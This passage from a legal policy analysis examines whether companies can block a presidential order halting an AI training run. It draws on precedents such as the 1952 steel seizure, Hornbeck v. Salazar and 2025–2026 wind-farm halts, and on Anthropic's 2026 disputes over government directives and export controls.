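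Government lawyers would cite both D.C. Circuit rulings in defence of order A, but those cases are a weak comparison. If the court had suspended the designation in April, the military would have had to keep using a supplier it didn't want. Blocking order A would not require the government to buy or use anything. The designation also left Anthropic free to train any model it liked.

The government's better argument is about the harm a mistaken injunction could do. A wrongly halted company loses time and money, but if the officials are right about the danger and the judge lets the run finish, nobody may be able to undo the result. A judge who found the evidence credible could look for a compromise, such as halting the run for two weeks while she examined classified evidence in private, or letting it continue on condition that the company didn't release or copy the finished weights. Officials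 would have a far better chance of getting such a compromise if they wrote down their reasons before acting and didn't change them afterwards.

### Winning and being stopped again

An injunction may not last. In 1952 the appeals court suspended Judge Pine's ruling on the day he made it, and the government would surely ask for a suspension today. It could also withdraw the executive order and issue a better one.

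On 28 May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April and killed 11 workers. The suspension stopped work on 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued, and in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension on 22 June. He thought that the Interior Department hadn't explained why it needed to stop every rig, and that its report had wrongly implied that outside experts supported the moratorium.

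The appeals court refused to revive the suspension. Four days later Salazar withdrew it and issued a new one with a fuller explanation, and most drilling remained halted until October. Feldman held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the new suspension hadn't violated his injunction as written.

How long a win protects a company therefore depends on which claim succeeds. If a judge blocks order A because the reasons were poor, officials can quickly write better ones. Better reasons won't help if she blocks it because the president has no power to halt a training run. A company would want to argue both points, but only the second, the argument from the steel case, gives lasting protection.

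### Complying before any ruling

Even successful challengers lose several weeks. The table counts the days from each order to the first court decision that blocked it.

| Order | Date issued | First decision blocking it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 30 April 1952 | 22 |
| Drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | 22 June 2010 | 25 |
| Revolution Wind halt | 22 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 31 |
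| Pause on five wind farms | 22 December 2025 | 12 January to 2 February 2026 | 21 to 42 |
| Trump's and Hegseth's directives against Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 |
| Export letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | None before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | – |

At that pace, a company that won its case against order A would still lose between a quarter and a half of the 90 days. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, less time than any of these courts took to act.

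Anthropic responded differently to its two disputes with the government in 2026. It sued ten days after the February directives, which it said could cost it billions of dollars that year. In June it switched off its models the same night and negotiated. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* called the withdrawal voluntary "in a manner of speaking", since the company was acting under threat of penalties. Negotiation could also resolve the June dispute quickly, because a better filter might satisfy the officials.

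Equinor made a similar calculation in April 2025, when the Interior Department halted Empire Wind for the first time. The company said it was losing up to $50 million a week. It considered suing but kept negotiating, and the department let work resume after about a month. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next project has good reason to accept a short halt, even if its lawyers think it is unlawful.

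Customers can sometimes sue when the company won't. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June over the letter to Anthropic. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which Legion said was integral to its platform. Hornbeck had also sued over an order that stopped its customers' work rather than its own, so Legion had some chance.

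But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which left little for a judge to block. No ruling on whether the letter was lawful has been reported.

A company can try to continue its case after the order ends. Courts may still decide a dispute if the challenged action is too short to litigate fully and the same company is likely to face it again, and a 90-day halt could easily qualify. Officials also can't always end a case by stopping the challenged conduct. Lin refused to let the government rely on its change of conduct, because the government was still defending its earlier actions and might repeat them. To use either argument, a company would have to keep suing after getting its model or training run back, and few directors would want to do that.

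If a training run is dangerous, it is better for the company to stop it before contesting the order, and the company can comply under protest, as the steelmakers did. But a president can also get a company to obey a baseless order if the pause is brief and the company would lose more by fighting than by pausing.

The 1952 rule has some force even without a lawsuit, because government lawyers know they might have to defend the order in court. That gives them a reason to look for a statute first, and in June they used export law. It gives them another reason to prefer private requests, like the one to OpenAI, to written orders.
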